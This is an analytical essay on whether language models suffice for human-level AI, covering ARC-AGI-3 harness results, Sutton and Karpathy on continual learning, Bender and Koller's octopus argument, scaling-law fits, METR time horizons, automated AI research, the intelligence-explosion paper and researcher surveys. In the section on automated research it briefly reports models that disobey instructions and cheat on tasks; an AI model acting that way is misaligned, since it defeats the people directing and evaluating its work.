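ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. The player must learn by trial and error what the controls do, what the goal is, and how to reach it. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions it needs. The best model scored 0.50% in March. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under ARC Prize's standard conditions and 99.9% under different conditions.

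The two results come from different harnesses, the programs that show the model the state of the game and carry out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

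| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly matters. Astra therefore did worse on the Standard harness mostly because it lost its earlier thinking, not because it couldn't work out the games. OpenAI had reported the same effect in July for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Standard harness is still the right one for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.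 But 99.9% is a fair measure of what Astra can do when it keeps its earlier thinking, and people also rely on memory when they play games.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among players who completed it, from a pool of about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize says it had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI.

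Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games cover only a small part of that. They are deterministic, have fixed goals, and end. The foundation had already said when it released the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

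Marcus also objected when Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. He replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* complains that Marcus helped write one definition of AGI and then turned to the ten harder requirements of a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence. The complaint is reasonable, but it does not address Huang's failure to define AGI.

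Chollet's own formula gives another reason for caution, because it divides by prior knowledge as well as experience, while action efficiency counts only a player's experience inside the game. An LLM has an enormous amount of prior knowledge, possibly including practice on similar puzzles that its developers generated for the purpose. So Astra can be more efficient than people by ARC-AGI-3's measure and much less efficient by the definition that inspired the test. Nobody knows how to quantify the prior knowledge of an LLM, or of a person, whose brain evolved over hundreds of millions of years.

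Chollet's opinion of LLMs has changed along with the scores. In a 2024 interview he doubted that LLM-only or scaling-driven methods would solve ARC, though he called it an empirical question, according to *On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast and the cruxes of scaling*, a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. He also said that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI by five to ten years, which comes close to the marginal-role claim. Afifi-Sabet (2026) republished that remark in October 2026 in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, and a reader could easily mistake it for Chollet's current view. His complaint had narrowed by the end of 2025, when he wrote in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025) that large-scale *pretraining* had "plateaued on true generalization". In the spring of 2026 he said that rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress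 towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The improvement came within six months, and Chollet then reviewed the ARC Prize statement that calls Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization".

He now mostly disputes the claim that scaling alone is enough, and GPT-4.5's score of 0% supports his objection. The gains came after developers trained models to reason and gave them better ways to keep track of their work. If a model that was only pretrained matched people on ARC-AGI-3, that would be evidence against his view.

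It is harder to tell how far the gains reflect general ability. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared, leading models already passed the earlier tests easily but scored almost nothing on the new one. Their general ability may have grown a lot since then, or developers may have trained them for the new format. The best evidence of general ability would be a high score on a new kind of test the day it comes out, before developers could prepare for it.

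Astra's play also bears on the argument about symbols. It kept notes in its own compact algebraic shorthand, recording where objects were, which rules they followed and which moves to make next. In a separate trial in which it could run code, it wrote a small library of programs for a maze game with guards. Nobody programmed these symbols into Astra. Marcus could still say that it needed symbols to succeed, but a learned system that makes up its own rules when it needs them is closer to what Sutton would have predicted, although he did not expect it from an LLM.

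### Richard Sutton and Andrej Karpathy on learning from experience

A new employee spends months finding out which clients want short emails, which supplier delivers late, and who really makes the decisions. Sutton argues that no training set could contain all this, because the world is too big and every job has its own details. An LLM may have been trained on descriptions of many offices, but its weights stay fixed once developers release it, so half a year of work in one office doesn't change them.

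Sutton goes further in *Richard Sutton*, an interview recorded in September 2025 by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. For him, intelligence means achieving goals, and a system learns by acting and seeing what happens. If an agent sends a curt email and loses a client, the loss shows that the email was a mistake. He argues that pretraining provides no such test, only examples of what people wrote. In his view, LLMs can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and "they will not be surprised by what happens next".

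Sutton's alternative is an agent that learns throughout its life from reward. Rewards often come late, so the agent also learns a value function V, an estimate of how well things will eventually turn out. In temporal-difference learning, a method that Sutton developed, the agent learns from changes in that estimate:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the situation before an action and s′ the one after it, r is any immediate reward, and γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose γ is 1 and a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 50%. It captures a rook, and the estimate rises to 70%. The game is not over, so r is 0, but δ is 0.2, and the program becomes more likely to make such captures without having to wait for the end of the game.

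Patel suggested a compromise, in which developers start with an LLM and then let it learn from experience. Sutton rejected this, saying that starting with human knowledge could work in theory but had always turned out badly in practice, because researchers get locked into it. He had argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods that use more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. AlphaZero's success fits his argument. It learned Go by playing against itself and became stronger than AlphaGo, which had started from human games. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can play millions of games against itself at no risk. An agent learning to email clients cannot practice this way, because its mistakes could lose real clients.

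Sutton also thinks the dispute over symbols is over. He says that general methods such as search and learning, once known as weak methods, "have just totally won" against systems built on human knowledge. If he is right, Marcus's proposal to program in the rules of the world would repeat an old mistake.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, appeared on the same podcast a month later. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy*, he shares the complaint about learning but almost none of the reasoning behind it. He says you cannot tell an LLM something and expect it to remember it. People build up a store of recent events during the day, and the brain seems to distil some of it into lasting memory during sleep, but LLMs have no equivalent.

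Patel calculated that a model stores far less per token from its pretraining than from a text it is processing. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, so its weights hold about 0.07 bits per token. Its working memory takes up about 320 kilobytes for each token of the text it is processing, some 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. The working memory is sharp, but it starts empty in each new session and would be expensive to keep. If an office job involves 50,000 tokens of reading and conversation a day, the working memory for 250 working days would fill about 4 terabytes.

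Karpathy and Sutton disagree about how animals learn, and therefore about what to build. Sutton says that imitation is not a basic process of animal learning and that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Karpathy points to the zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes of birth. That ability evolved, and since engineers cannot rerun evolution, he regards pretraining on human text as a crude but practical substitute. His view comes partly from a failed project at OpenAI, where he worked on an agent that was supposed to learn to use web pages by trial and error but almost never stumbled on a reward. Developers now train such agents successfully on top of LLMs.

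Karpathy also criticizes the reinforcement learning that LLM developers use, because it reinforces every step of a successful attempt, including the mistaken ones. He calls this "sucking supervision through a straw". Sutton's temporal-difference learning might fix this weakness, because it evaluates steps along the way. But Karpathy doubts that people use reinforcement learning for intellectual tasks at all.

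Both men's objection assumes that lasting knowledge has to go into the weights. A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast with Richard Sutton*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that continual learning can be a property of a whole system without being a property of the LLM inside it. Astra's results give this some support. Within a single game it discovered rules that nobody had told it, and in the maze game it wrote a program that checked its predictions against what happened, which is hard to reconcile with Sutton's remark about surprise. But a game is short, and the harness keeps everything in one place. Six months of office work would produce far too much to keep in full, and a system that condenses it into notes has to guess what will matter later. We can't tell from Astra's performance at games whether it would improve on GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory in the test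 by Hendrycks and colleagues.

Karpathy has since changed his mind about part of this. In October 2025 he said that agents did not work, partly because they lacked continual learning, and expected the problems to take about a decade to fix. (The interview's title puts AGI a decade away, but most of his remarks about a decade concern agents.) The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* reports that he then concluded that coding agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December. By February 2026 he was giving agents jobs that would have taken a weekend three months earlier, though they still needed human direction and taste, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is unrecognizable now that AI agents actually work*. In May he joined Anthropic to help start a team that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research,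 according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). So agents became very useful to him even though they still lacked the kind of memory he had asked for. Programming may be a favourable case, though, because the code itself records most of what an agent needs to know.

Karpathy says scaling alone is not enough, but he calls the missing pieces "tractable" and thinks AI in ten years will probably still consist of giant neural networks trained by gradient descent, the current method of adjusting their weights. Sutton accepts the marginal-role claim because he thinks LLMs are the wrong place to start.

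If an LLM-based agent with fixed weights and a file of notes were as good at a job after six months as a person with six months' experience, that would count against both Karpathy's and Sutton's views. If developers instead got the same result by distilling each day's work into an LLM's weights, Karpathy would have been right about what was missing, but Sutton would still have been wrong about LLMs.

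### Bender and Koller on meaning

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), written when GPT-2 was a recent model, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and something outside language, namely what speakers want to achieve with them, which they call intents. Someone who says "It's cold in here" might want another person to close the window. Understanding the expression means working out that intent. A language model's training data contains many expressions but no intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that the model has no way to learn how the two are related.

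In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and message each other through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies that it is a great idea, as B often did, and A suspects nothing. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice on building a weapon. The octopus cannot help because it does not know what a bear or a stick is.

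Current chatbots can answer the question about the bear. This is weaker evidence against Bender and Koller's argument than it seems, because the octopus had only heard two people chatting, while LLMs are trained on text that includes survival guides. Bender and Koller could say that a chatbot is repeating advice that somebody wrote with real bears in mind.

A better reply disputes the premise that text carries no information about what lies behind it. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. They then trained a second, simple network that could identify, from the first one's internal activity, which squares were empty and which held black or white discs. When they altered that activity as if a disc had changed colour, the model's predicted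 moves changed to suit the altered board. The model had reconstructed the board because the board best explained the patterns in the moves. However, unlike Othello moves, which determine the board exactly, what people write does not exactly determine the state of the world.

Bender and Koller still have a point about labels. If every English text swapped the words "coconut" and "mango", along with every description of the two fruits, a learner who had only text would see the same patterns and could not tell which fruit was which. But it might need very little help to find out. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) gave language models a few examples linking words such as "left" to positions in a simple grid written out as text. The largest model could then often apply related words that the examples had not covered. It had apparently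 learned from text how the words relate to each other, and needed only a few examples to connect them to the grid.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning Without Reference in Large Language Models*, reject the definition itself. They argue that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. For example, most people have never come across a black hole but understand the term reasonably well, almost entirely from words.

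Taken strictly, the octopus argument rules out less than any of the other objections, because it applies only to systems that learn from text alone. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some meaning if its data also contained suitable links to the world. Images provide such links, as does reinforcement learning in which a program runs the model's code and reports whether it worked. The argument therefore counts against scaling up text-only models but leaves the extended-system claim open. Because it is about what is possible in principle, good answers alone cannot refute it, and the experiment with Othello is more direct evidence against it than any exam result. Most definitions of human-level AI concern only what a system can do. Under those definitions, the objection matters only if the lack of understanding eventually causes the system to fail, as it did with the bear.

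Sutton would agree with Bender and Koller that text is a second-hand account of the world, but they disagree about what a child has that an LLM lacks. Bender and Koller stress the role of other people. Infants learn words for things that they and an adult are both paying attention to, and in one experiment Bender and Koller cite, babies learned the sounds of a foreign language from a person in the room but not from a recording. Sutton thinks an infant waving its hands about is already doing the important kind of learning, and that language is a "small veneer" on top.

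## The case that language models are enough, or nearly enough

The optimists' case rests on four premises.

1. Language models' prediction errors shrink predictably as developers scale them up.
2. Models that predict text better also become more capable across a broad range of tasks.
3. Developers can continue the trend long enough to reach human level.
4. More training, better tools or AI-run research will close whatever gaps scaling leaves.

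The scaling-alone claim depends on the first three premises holding almost completely. The extended-system claim depends on them less, because new kinds of training and tools could make up for a slowdown in scaling.

### Loss falls predictably with scale

Loss is the average penalty a model receives per token, the penalty that fell from 3.0 to 0.5 as the model in the earlier example learned to expect 408 after "17 × 24 =". Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

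L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the model's number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what people will write next. The second and third terms are the extra loss due to the model's limited size and its limited training, respectively. A, B, α and β are constants the researchers estimated from their measurements. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the two terms shrink.

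The published value of β was 0.28. Doubling the data therefore cuts the data term by about 18%, since 2^(−0.28) is about 0.82. The next doubling cuts what remains by another 18%, but it takes twice as many new tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues' analysis implied that DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, was too big for the 300 billion tokens it had trained on. To test the analysis at a much larger scale, they used the same computing power as Gopher to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks and scored more than 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam.

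The fitted numbers were partly wrong, though. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart and repeated the fit. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding β to two decimals added further error.

| | Original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| E, the loss of a perfect predictor | 1.69 | 1.82 |
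| α, the exponent for model size | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| β, the exponent for data | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Reduction in the data term when data doubles | 18% | 22% |
| Best number of training tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

The corrected fit agrees with the recipe that Hoffmann and colleagues actually used for Chinchilla, which their own formula did not.

With the corrected values, the formula gives Chinchilla a loss of about 1.97, of which 1.82 is E, the part that scaling can't remove. A loss of 1.97 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%, while a perfect predictor would give it about 16%. Halving the rest of the loss would take about 6.7 times as much data and 7.3 times as many parameters, and therefore about 49 times as much computing power, which grows with the product of the two. So loss falls predictably, but each further improvement takes far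 more computing power than the one before.

Researchers are still revising the formula. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that it misjudges the loss when a model is very large for its data or very small for it. The formula treats size and data as independent, but in their measurements increasing both together helped more than the separate effects predict. They raised the sum of the last two terms to a power k, which they also estimated:

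L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

On their own training runs, this reduced the average error from 5.2% to 0.7% for models well beyond the fitted range. On another group's runs, the error fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%. The two formulas also give best ratios of data to parameters that differ by a factor of 100 at the scale of the largest models.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that even very small models, with as few as 4 million parameters, follow a scaling law. The law appeared clearly only when the researchers tried at least 64 training settings for each model size. They also warn that small errors compound when such a law is used to predict the loss of much larger models. I still think this is the best-supported of the four premises, because different groups have found that loss falls smoothly with scale, and their disagreements are about the exact curve.

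### From lower loss to broader ability

A model can improve greatly at one skill while its average loss barely changes. Suppose that only one token in ten thousand depends on multiplication. If the model's probability for such tokens rises from 5% to 60%, the model has learned a new skill, but its average loss falls by only about 0.00025. The formula could therefore predict the average loss almost perfectly without predicting when the model will learn to multiply.

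Performance on particular tasks is often hard to predict. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the others, the results were too noisy to extrapolate, showed no trend, got worse, changed direction, or jumped suddenly. The pattern for a single task could also change with details such as the number of answer choices.

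This sounds worse for the optimists than it is, because a sudden jump counts as unpredictable even though the model has improved. Lourie, Cho and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that gives some support to the link between loss and ability. It found that models trained on the same data that reach the same loss have the same abilities, even when their sizes and designs differ. So we can expect two such models with a loss of 1.9 to be about equally good, but we can't predict from this what a model with a loss of 1.85 will be able to do if nobody has built one.

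METR's time horizons measure ability more directly. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

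| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (evaluation) | at least 16 hours |

The first three figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* of January 2026. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon doubled at least eight times in three years, about once every four and a half months. METR's longer series, which starts in 2019, gives an average of one doubling about every six and a half months.

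These figures also let us estimate the error rate per step in LeCun's argument about compounding errors. If we count each minute of human work as one step, GPT-4's horizon corresponds to an 18% chance per step of a fatal error, meaning one that the agent does not notice and repair. Mythos Preview's horizon corresponds to a chance of at most 0.07%. The chance has therefore fallen by a factor of about 250, and LeCun's argument depends on there being no such fall.

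A horizon of 16 hours does not mean that a model can replace an employee for two days, because the model fails half the time on tasks of that length. It reaches an 80% success rate only on much shorter tasks. METR's tasks have clear goals and results that a program can usually score, while much office work has neither. The people METR timed were also new to each task, so someone who had worked on the same code for years might finish much faster. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its tests contain too few long tasks, so a horizon reported as "at least 16 hours" could be 17 hours or 60.

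The horizons are strong evidence that LLM-based systems have become much more capable at this kind of work. They are weaker evidence for the second premise, because the later models also had far more reinforcement learning than GPT-4, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain came from lower loss.

### How long the trend can continue

If the horizon doubles every four months, agents will go from managing 16-hour tasks in March 2026 to managing 500-hour tasks, about three months of full-time work, around the end of 2027. If it doubles every seven months, they will get there in early 2029. Both dates assume that nothing disrupts the trend, though at least two obstacles could.

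One is data. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to exhaust it sometime between 2026 and 2032. If a model has trained on 30 trillion tokens, the corrected Chinchilla formula implies that halving the data term would take about 200 trillion, which is most of that stock. Halving it again would take 1,300 trillion, more than four times the stock. This calculation extrapolates far beyond the models used to fit the formula, but it suggests that ordinary pretraining on human text can produce one more big improvement and probably not two.

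Developers have ways around the limit on human text. In a 2023 study of training with limited data, Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeating a text up to four times is almost as good as using new text. Models can also write practice material for other models, and reinforcement learning relies more on problems with checkable answers than on prose. The limit is therefore a much bigger problem for the scaling-alone claim than for the extended-system claim.

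The other constraint is money. At constant prices, a system that needs 49 times the computing power of one that cost $500 million would cost about $25 billion. Chips get cheaper, and a few companies could raise that much, but they could not repeat a 49-fold increase many times. Lourie, Cho and colleagues also cite estimates that most of the cost of developing a model comes from experiments, not the final training run.

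I think the trend could plausibly continue for another two or three years, long enough to produce very capable agents. If human-level AI needed ten more years at this pace, data and money would run short well before then.

### New training, tools and automated research

The last premise has already held once, when a weakness that many people had blamed on the design of LLMs turned out to be largely a matter of training. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on a 2024 mathematics competition for talented school students, while its new reasoning model o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. OpenAI attributed the gain to reinforcement learning and to the extra time o1 spent reasoning, and accuracy kept rising as OpenAI increased either one.

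Optimists expect the problems of memory and learning on the job to be solved too. Some go further and argue that developers won't need to find the solutions themselves, because AI systems will soon do the research.

The most prominent statement of this argument is a paper of 28 September 2026, which GovAI summarizes in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* Its authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Andrew Barto, who developed much of reinforcement learning with Sutton. According to Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026), they wrote in a personal capacity. By "intelligence explosion" they mean AI speeding up AI research so much that years of progress take months or less.

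The mechanism is a loop in which AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do more research. A few thousand people now work on the most advanced models. Training another good researcher takes years, but a company can copy an AI researcher as often as its computers allow. By the paper's estimate, one leading company could run the equivalent of millions of researchers.

Whether the loop speeds up depends on what economists call the returns to research effort, r. Roughly, r is the number of times the AI workforce doubles in effectiveness when total research effort doubles. If r is 1.5, doubling the effort makes the workforce about 2.8 times as effective. That is more than the next round of progress requires, so that round comes sooner. If r is 0.8, the workforce becomes only 1.7 times as effective, and each round takes longer than the last. According to 董 in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*,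 an article on a Chinese financial news site, the paper cites estimates of r from three areas of AI research, ranging from about 1.2 to 1.9. If AI did all the research and returns stayed that high, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

The estimates of r come from a period when companies were also buying far more computers, so they may not hold for millions of AI researchers who have to share the same machines. If most of the cost of a new model lies in experiments, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues report, then a hundred times as many researchers can't run a hundred times as many large experiments. They could choose their experiments better, and small experiments may be more informative than people thought, but a large training run still takes months. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) lists obstacles that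 the authors themselves name, including shortages of data and computing power, training runs of three months or more, and models that disobey instructions and cheat on tasks. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) adds diminishing returns and the difficulty of automating the whole research process.

The figures on how much research AI already does come from the AI companies. Anthropic reported that its systems did 26% of its internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March. AI also wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. Outsiders cannot check these figures, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The gap between Anthropic's two percentages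 suggests that some parts of the work were harder to hand over to AI than writing code.

Even if the 26% is accurate, it does not imply much acceleration yet. If AI did that share of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would finish about 1.35 times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to take over at least 90% of the work, including whatever people find hardest to delegate, so it matters whether AI automates most of the research or all of it. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters with long timelines should revise their assumptions once AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic was about halfway to that threshold in August and would cross it soon if AI's share of the work kept growing at a similar rate.

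So far, nobody has shown that the loop sustains itself. According to Exame's account of the September paper, an explosion has not begun, though the newest systems are probably approaching the turning point. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score, should show an acceleration if there is one. In September 2026 Epoch estimated that the best score had grown by about 14 points a year over the previous two years, with no sign that growth had sped up again. The index could miss a recent change, because most models available by then were in development before Anthropic's share reached 26%.

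Small trials of whole research projects have been less encouraging than the companies' figures. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' own authors rejected both results. Two cases are weak evidence, and better models have come out since, but the outcome fits the common complaint that agents are better at carrying out a plan than at judging whether it was worth carrying out.

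Experts disagreed about this well before the latest figures. At a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), some saw the use of AI in research as a step towards full automation, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. The second view has since become harder to defend, but people can reject it without expecting an intelligence explosion.

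### What the best-known optimists claim

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, comes closest to defending the scaling-alone claim. He helped write the 2020 paper that made scaling laws famous. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2026, he said he still believed in what he had called the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" in 2017. In this view, clever techniques matter much less than computing power, data, training time and an objective that scales. He counts reinforcement learning as one such objective and says its results improve with scale much as pretraining did. His defence of scaling therefore includes much of the extended-system claim.

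According to Kahn, Amodei said at Davos in January 2026 that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and do "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two. By September, he wanted the industry to slow down, and he wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI's self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". If he expects Claude to help close the remaining gaps, his forecast no longer depends on scaling to close them all.

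Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, has become more optimistic. In November 2023 he told students in Cambridge that pushing language models further would not produce AGI and that the field needed another breakthrough. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1, he wrote on his blog that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI". By early 2026 he said that AI was beginning to move past AGI towards superintelligence. If reasoning models were the breakthrough he thought was needed, he was right in 2023 that scaling alone was not enough, and his later confidence rests on the extended-system claim. In September 2026 he agreed with Amodei that the industry should pace its progress. OpenAI's stated goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

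Both men run companies that have to raise enormous sums on the promise of this technology. Their forecasts have some value because their employees see unreleased models, but they are also part of the companies' pitch to investors.

Demis Hassabis is harder to classify. At Davos he said that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI and that it would not come from models built exactly like them. Besides memory and continual learning, he listed reasoning, planning and learning from a few examples as gaps. He also sets a higher bar for AGI than most, requiring it to match the best human scientists and artists and to come up with important conjectures as well as prove them. Even so, he expected it in five to ten years. He could hold either the extended-system claim or the component claim, depending on whether his "one or two more breakthroughs" turn out to be new basic ideas.

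Ilya Sutskever's change of mind is the most interesting, because he did as much as anyone to make scaling popular. He was OpenAI's chief scientist while it built the early GPT models, and now runs Safe Superintelligence. In a talk in December 2024, he said that pretraining as we know it would end, because computing power keeps growing while "we have but one internet". In an interview with Patel in November 2025, he divided the field's recent history into an age of research until 2020, an age of scaling until 2025, and a new age of research with much bigger computers.

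His main reason is that models generalize far worse than people do. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every known technique. Another student practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. A current model is a more extreme version of the first, which would explain why it can win contests but introduce a second bug when asked to fix one. A few days later he added that scaling would continue to bring improvements, but that "something important will continue to be missing".

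Sutskever therefore accepts that loss will keep falling but doubts that this will close the remaining gap. His view is close to the component claim, though he has said little about what the missing idea is or how much of an LLM it would leave in place. He too has a financial interest, because his small company has less computing power than OpenAI and so needs the next advance to come from ideas. Since the interview, agents have become much better at finishing long programming tasks, which weakens his example about bugs. That improvement does not show whether they learn as much from 100 hours of practice as a person does.

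Geoffrey Hinton defends the boldest form of the second premise. In a 2023 interview with The New Yorker, he argued that a model can become very good at predicting the next word only by understanding what people have said, so training it to predict forces it to understand. The experiment with Othello moves fits his argument, at least for a small and tidy world. According to the Wallstreetcn article by 董, Hinton wrote on 3 October 2026 that the idea of an intelligence explosion is old, but that many leading researchers have only recently come to believe it could happen soon.

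Yoshua Bengio spent years arguing that neural networks lacked something, and in a 2019 lecture he said that deep learning was good at fast, intuitive judgements but needed new methods for slow, deliberate reasoning. After ChatGPT he shortened his estimates of when human-level AI would arrive, and in July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that it might be only a few years or decades away. Reasoning models now do some of what he thought was missing, though mostly through ordinary reinforcement learning rather than the new designs he had in mind.

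Hinton and Bengio signed the September paper, while LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, did not take part, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. The paper is about what would follow if AI automated AI research, and it warns that governments should prepare. The split therefore does not show which of the three think LLMs are enough. Someone who gives such automation a 20% chance in the next few years could sincerely sign the paper, and could also expect the automated researchers' first achievement to be replacing the LLM.

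### Which claim success would support

Suppose that in 2029 a system matches people at every cognitive task. It is built around a transformer, was trained for years with reinforcement learning, has a large memory, and runs as a thousand copies that check each other's work.

If a system built on a language model reached human level without a new basic idea, the extended-system claim would be true. The truth of the scaling-alone claim depends on when someone made it, a problem it shares with survey questions about "current approaches". If the system needed large-scale reinforcement learning, a 2022 version of the claim was wrong, but a 2026 version might be right. This matters in practice because developers can also scale a new kind of training once it works. In OpenAI's results with o1, performance rose predictably with the amount of reinforcement learning.

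An experiment could distinguish between the two claims. Researchers would train a second model using pretraining alone, with as much computing power as went into the whole finished system, and compare the two. If the purely pretrained model came close, scaling alone would have been enough and the extensions would only have saved money. No company is likely to pay for this, but smaller versions are affordable. The evidence so far, including GPT-4.5's score of zero on ARC-AGI-2, suggests that the pretrained model would perform much worse.

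Automated research makes it harder to say which side is right. For example, LLM-based agents could discover a new learning method in 2028, and a system that uses it but contains no language model could reach human level a year later. Investors in LLM companies would be vindicated in a practical sense, because language models would have led to human-level AI. LeCun and Sutskever would also be right that the field had needed a new idea. Premise four would have come true in a way that refuted the extended-system claim.

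## What surveys of researchers have found

Most researchers surveyed about scaling doubt that it will be enough. We know much less about their views on the other three claims, because hardly anyone has asked them. People usually quote the result from AAAI, which asked directly about scaling and AGI. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed the most people, 4,260, for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, but they asked only whether AGI is inevitable.

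| Source | Dates of the answers | Respondents | What they judged | Result | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* | May–June 2022 | 327 | Scaling existing techniques can solve any important NLP problem | 17% agree | Scaling alone, for language tasks only |
| *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* | May–June 2022 | 327 | Recent large models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% agree | The component claim or a stronger one |
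| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 1,714 | When HLMI will be feasible | 50% chance by 2047 | None |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 | AGI is inevitable | 51% agree | None |
| AAAI (2025) | Summer 2024 to spring 2025, at the widest | At most 475 | Scaling up current approaches will yield AGI | 76% say unlikely or very unlikely | Scaling alone |
| Højer and colleagues | November 2024–January 2025 | 303 | Current LLM-based systems are intelligent | 29% agree | None |
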